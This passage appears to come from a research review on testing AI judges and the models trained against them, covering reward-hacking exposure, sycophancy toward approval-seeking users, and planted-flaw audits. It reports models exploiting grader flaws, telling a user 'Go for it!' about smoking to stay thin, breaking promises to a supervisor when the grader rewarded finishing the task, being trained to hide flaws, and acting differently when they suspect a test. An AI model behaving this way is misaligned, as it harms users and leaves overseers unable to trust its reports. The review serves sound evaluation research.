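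Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had lower agreement than that. A judge can also pass by siding with the majority and ignoring a smaller group with different tastes.

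Neither test can detect a bias that people and the judge share. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, the AI judges' satisfaction scores followed the human ratings about as closely as the raters followed one another, but the human ratings did not indicate whether the agent had done its job. A judge that reproduced such ratings could replace the human raters but would miss the same failures.

A judge that matches held-out human judgements on one model's answers may not match them on another's. Researchers should therefore test the judge on answers from both policies in the matched comparison, including answers from the latest checkpoints, where the AI-feedback policy has had the most training to score well with a judge.

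## Probing for failures that averages hide

A large human evaluation can show that a model has got worse overall, but a loss confined to one kind of question or one group of users may barely change the average. Testers can look for such losses with probes, which are small tests aimed at a particular failure. Some probes test the judge before training, when it is still easy to correct, and others test the trained model.

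### Counting the judge's mistakes

Yue and Vance recommend giving the judge answers known to be right and counting how many it rejects for each kind of question. If nobody has checked the answers, testers can use those on which nearly all of the untrained model's samples agree, although a model is sometimes consistently wrong. If the judge rejects most of the right answers to one kind of question, training will probably make the model stop answering questions of that kind.

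The number of right answers a judge rejects predicts the size of the loss only roughly. In the experiment with the capitals of former states, models lost at most 12% of the capitals they had known when the judge rejected two or fewer of the twelve right training answers, 5–65% when it rejected four to six, and 28–98% when it rejected seven or more. A developer who checks only a sample of the training questions also needs enough of each kind, because a judge that rejects 4 of 12 sampled answers could have a true rejection rate for that kind anywhere from about 14% to 61%.

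Testers should also count the wrong answers that the judge accepts. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of research on imperfect graders, concludes that most judge errors are of this kind. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared five judges with a panel of three stronger models on lists of criteria for medical and science answers. All five judges wrongly passed more criteria than they wrongly failed. For GPT-4o-mini on science, 19.8% of verdicts were wrong passes and 4.4% were wrong failures. Making a judge stricter may just replace wrong passes with wrong failures, as it did in Yue and Vance's experiment.

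### Predicting which mistakes the policy will find

A judge's mistake does no harm in training if the policy never writes the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore estimate how often each mistake will earn a reward. If the policy writes $N$ answers per training step, a share $p$ of them have a certain flaw, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of those, the flaw's "exposure" is

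$$E=N\,p\,f$$

A flaw's exposure is the average number of times it is rewarded per step at the start of training. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and gets past the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A flaw that appears in only 0.3% of answers but gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. The policy should exploit the more common flaw first, even though the judge catches a larger share of its cases.

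Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with seven judges, all of which were given the correct answer. They studied 14 known kinds of answer that contain no real work but that some judges accept. On its own, the policy wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning examples at different rates. They measured the exposure of each kind before reinforcement learning began.

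The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the flaw that the judge accepted most often would have correctly identified the first exploited flaw in six of those runs, and choosing the one that the policy wrote most often would have done so in two. In six further runs with only two planted flaws, Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first and roughly when.

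Blocking a known flaw helped little. The researchers blocked one flaw in each of four runs. In two of these, it was the flaw that the policy had exploited first in the original run, and the policy began exploiting another only 10 to 20 steps later than before. The researchers had correctly predicted the first flaw in three of the four runs. A judge's overall accuracy was also a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges trained against the same starting policies, the one with 98% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93% accuracy was exploited in one.

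All the exploitation happened on hard problems. With GRPO, a wrongly accepted answer stands out when most of the other answers to the same question fail. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%. Testers should therefore measure exposure on questions that the policy usually gets wrong.

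The method predicts only the first flaw, and in several runs another flaw later replaced it. The planted flaws were also much cruder than a bias towards detail or confidence. Policies already write many detailed wrong answers, so such a bias could have high exposure from the start, but Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

How fast a flaw spreads may depend on how easily the policy can produce it. Wang and colleagues directly asked their small policy to produce each feature that their biased judges rewarded. The policy included the required words every time and praised itself 95% of the time, but produced the required format only 66% of the time. The format was the only exploited feature that spread slowly during training.

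### Breaking results down by question and by user

After training, testers can count refusals by kind of question, then repeat the test with refusals blocked to see whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. They can also break results down by user, because a loss may affect only some users.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on conversations with simulated users in three settings: therapy, general advice and political questions. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to answers that were bad for them in the long run. The reward was an AI judge's prediction of each user's satisfaction. A different AI model then scored how harmful the answers were, and the researchers compared the average scores for gameable users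 and the others.

In one published example, an aspiring fashion model wants approval for taking up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot replies, "Go for it!" The chatbot advises a stressed new parent who is also considering smoking to ask a healthcare provider about managing stress. The two messages differ in more than how much the user wants approval, so this pair only illustrates the problem.

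Larger models showed a smaller gap between the two groups in therapy but a larger one in the other settings. The correlation between model size and the largest gap during training was −0.84 for therapy, +0.81 for general advice and +0.72 for political questions. In therapy, the instructions described gameable users as easily persuaded, while in the other settings the model had to infer this from how the users wrote. When Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice setting more like therapy, the pattern became similar to that for therapy. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings but also to be better at noticing users who want approval.

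Testing the models before training would not have been enough. Most of the seven safety benchmarks failed to predict the gap. A sycophancy benchmark predicted it well for general advice but not for therapy. The gap before training was also a poor predictor.

The three researchers also rated 150 answers. The AI evaluator agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.79 versus 0.81, where 1 is perfect), but it rated the therapy and advice answers as less harmful than they did. The reward came from an AI judge imitating users' approval, so the experiment is better evidence about rewarding approval than about replacing people with AI. Real users may also behave differently.

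### Changing one feature at a time

A breakdown can show where a model got worse without showing what the judge rewarded. To find that out, testers can edit an answer so that only one feature changes, such as its tone, while the facts and usefulness stay the same. In the earlier formula for a judge's score, the quality $q$ then cancels:

$$J(x,y')-J(x,y)=b(x,y')-b(x,y)+\text{noise}$$

where $y$ is the original answer and $y'$ the edited one. Averaged over many pairs, the difference estimates the judge's bias towards that feature. OpenAI's audit of creature words compared different answers to the same task, which is easier but leaves other differences between the answers.

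Testers can choose features to edit by checking which ones correlate with reward. Eshuijs and colleagues found that cautious phrases and refusals correlated with lower rewards in all three settings. In therapy and general advice, suggesting a professional also correlated with lower rewards, while asking the user a question correlated with higher ones. These features often occur together, so adding or removing only the referral would show whether the judge penalises referrals themselves. Human raters can compare the same original and edited answers. If they share the AI judge's preference, replacing the judge with people would not remove the bias.

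### Re-scoring with other judges and with people

A judge not used in training can expose the training judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b to grade its answers against written criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly passed by the training judge were rejected by all three panel models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, made far fewer of these mistakes, and its share stayed at 15–21% for medical questions and 19–28% for science.

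But the criteria themselves were also flawed. When the panel used them to compare medical answers from before and after training with gpt-oss-120b, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers on a seven-point scale without the criteria, and those ratings changed as follows.

| Quality | Change after training |
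|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

In the sets of criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. During training, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Critics of AI feedback predict a similar result, though here it was partly caused by the criteria the judge was given. The model's score on HealthBench, which also uses written criteria, rose throughout the run, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have missed the increase in false claims.

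The panel could have its own biases. Its members matched human experts reasonably well on individual criteria, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask people to compare whole answers. Experts could make these comparisons for a sample of prompts, including some where the panel's preference changed when it no longer saw the criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a cheaper check that needs no other judge. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when they removed the criteria. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to behave as if the criteria were in its prompt. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising until near the end of training. The check can therefore help developers decide when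 to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault in the criteria.

### Whether the model follows its grader

A model can score well because it has learned to work out what its grader wants. When the grader wants the same things as users and developers, this model behaves just like one trying to serve them, so a quality score can't tell the two apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by making models believe that graders, users and developers wanted different things.

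They used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these documents, the grader rewarded one coding style, such as single quotation marks, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs written in style $f$, the model's preference for the grader is

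$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\text{ other party does not})-R(\text{other party wants } f,\text{ grader does not})$$

The result is 1 if the model always sides with the grader, −1 if it always sides with the other party and 0 if it ignores both. The documents had to describe a conflict because, in early trials, models that learned what one party wanted often assumed that the others wanted it too.

Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed much less.

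Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to complete its coding task.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

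The results across graders show that the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what the grader seemed to reward. A tester who saw only the results for a grader that rewarded honesty would have concluded that this checkpoint was more honest.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party for all three on short Python tasks, but on the other three tests the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. This version preferred the grader by an average of 86 percentage points on short Python tasks, compared with 33 for the original model.

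The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Getting the models to act on the invented documents also took a lot of adjustment, so a result near zero might only mean that the documents had little effect. The grader in the documents was an automated code grader, and there was no comparison model trained on human feedback. Running this probe on two matched models, one trained on AI feedback and the other on human feedback, would show whether AI feedback makes a model more likely to follow its grader.

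### Planting a known flaw

When testers find nothing wrong, the model may be sound or their methods may be weak. A positive control helps distinguish these cases. Someone plants a flaw in a model, and testers who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a planted tendency to exploit rewards.

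Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 flaws, such as flattery, agreeing with users' mistakes or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit their flaws. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses at its flaw, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

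Testers can use these rates to work out how much reassurance a clean result provides. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a flaw, and uses a method that finds the flaw 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, there is still about a 30% chance that the model has the flaw. If the method's success rate were 35.5%, that chance would be 39%. The exercise also needs some models with no planted flaw, so that testers can measure false alarms.

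Flaws that affected only some users were harder to find. One model gave uncritical praise to researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally, and the investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with it. When a tool made the model write users' messages, many of them came from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the flaw in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A similar tool could suggest groups of users that testers would not have thought to compare.

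Models that have got worse by accident may be easier to examine because nobody has trained them to hide their faults, but those faults may also be less distinct than planted ones. Wang and colleagues ran a control closer to AI feedback by planting the bias in the judge. An AI agent that saw the prompts, answers and scores, but not the planted bonus, detected the exploitation in all six runs where it occurred. On average, it placed the start within 20 steps of the reference point. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed three of the six.

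### What probes can miss

Most probes find only what someone thought to look for. Lyu and colleagues could predict exploitation only for flaws already on their list. In *AuditBench*, the investigator's success rate fell to 30.9% when it used a tool that supplied conversations from a fixed set of scenarios focused on sabotage. With this tool, it found an excessive concern for animals in 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 with ordinary chat, partly because it followed up the tool's suggestions instead of exploring for itself. Testers should therefore also read a sample of ordinary answers without a checklist.

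Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and late-2026 models often suspect one. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated them as a test and chose the users' style. This is one reason they used fine-tuning to change models' beliefs, but they warn that future models might recognise that too. The problem extends beyond these probes. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

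A model that recognises a sycophancy test might correct the user's mistake in the test but go along with the same mistake in ordinary conversation. Testers should use real users' requests where they can, because these are less likely to look like tests than invented dilemmas are. They should also check whether the two policies in a matched comparison identify prompts as likely tests equally often, because the one that does so more often could do better on the probes without being any better in ordinary use.
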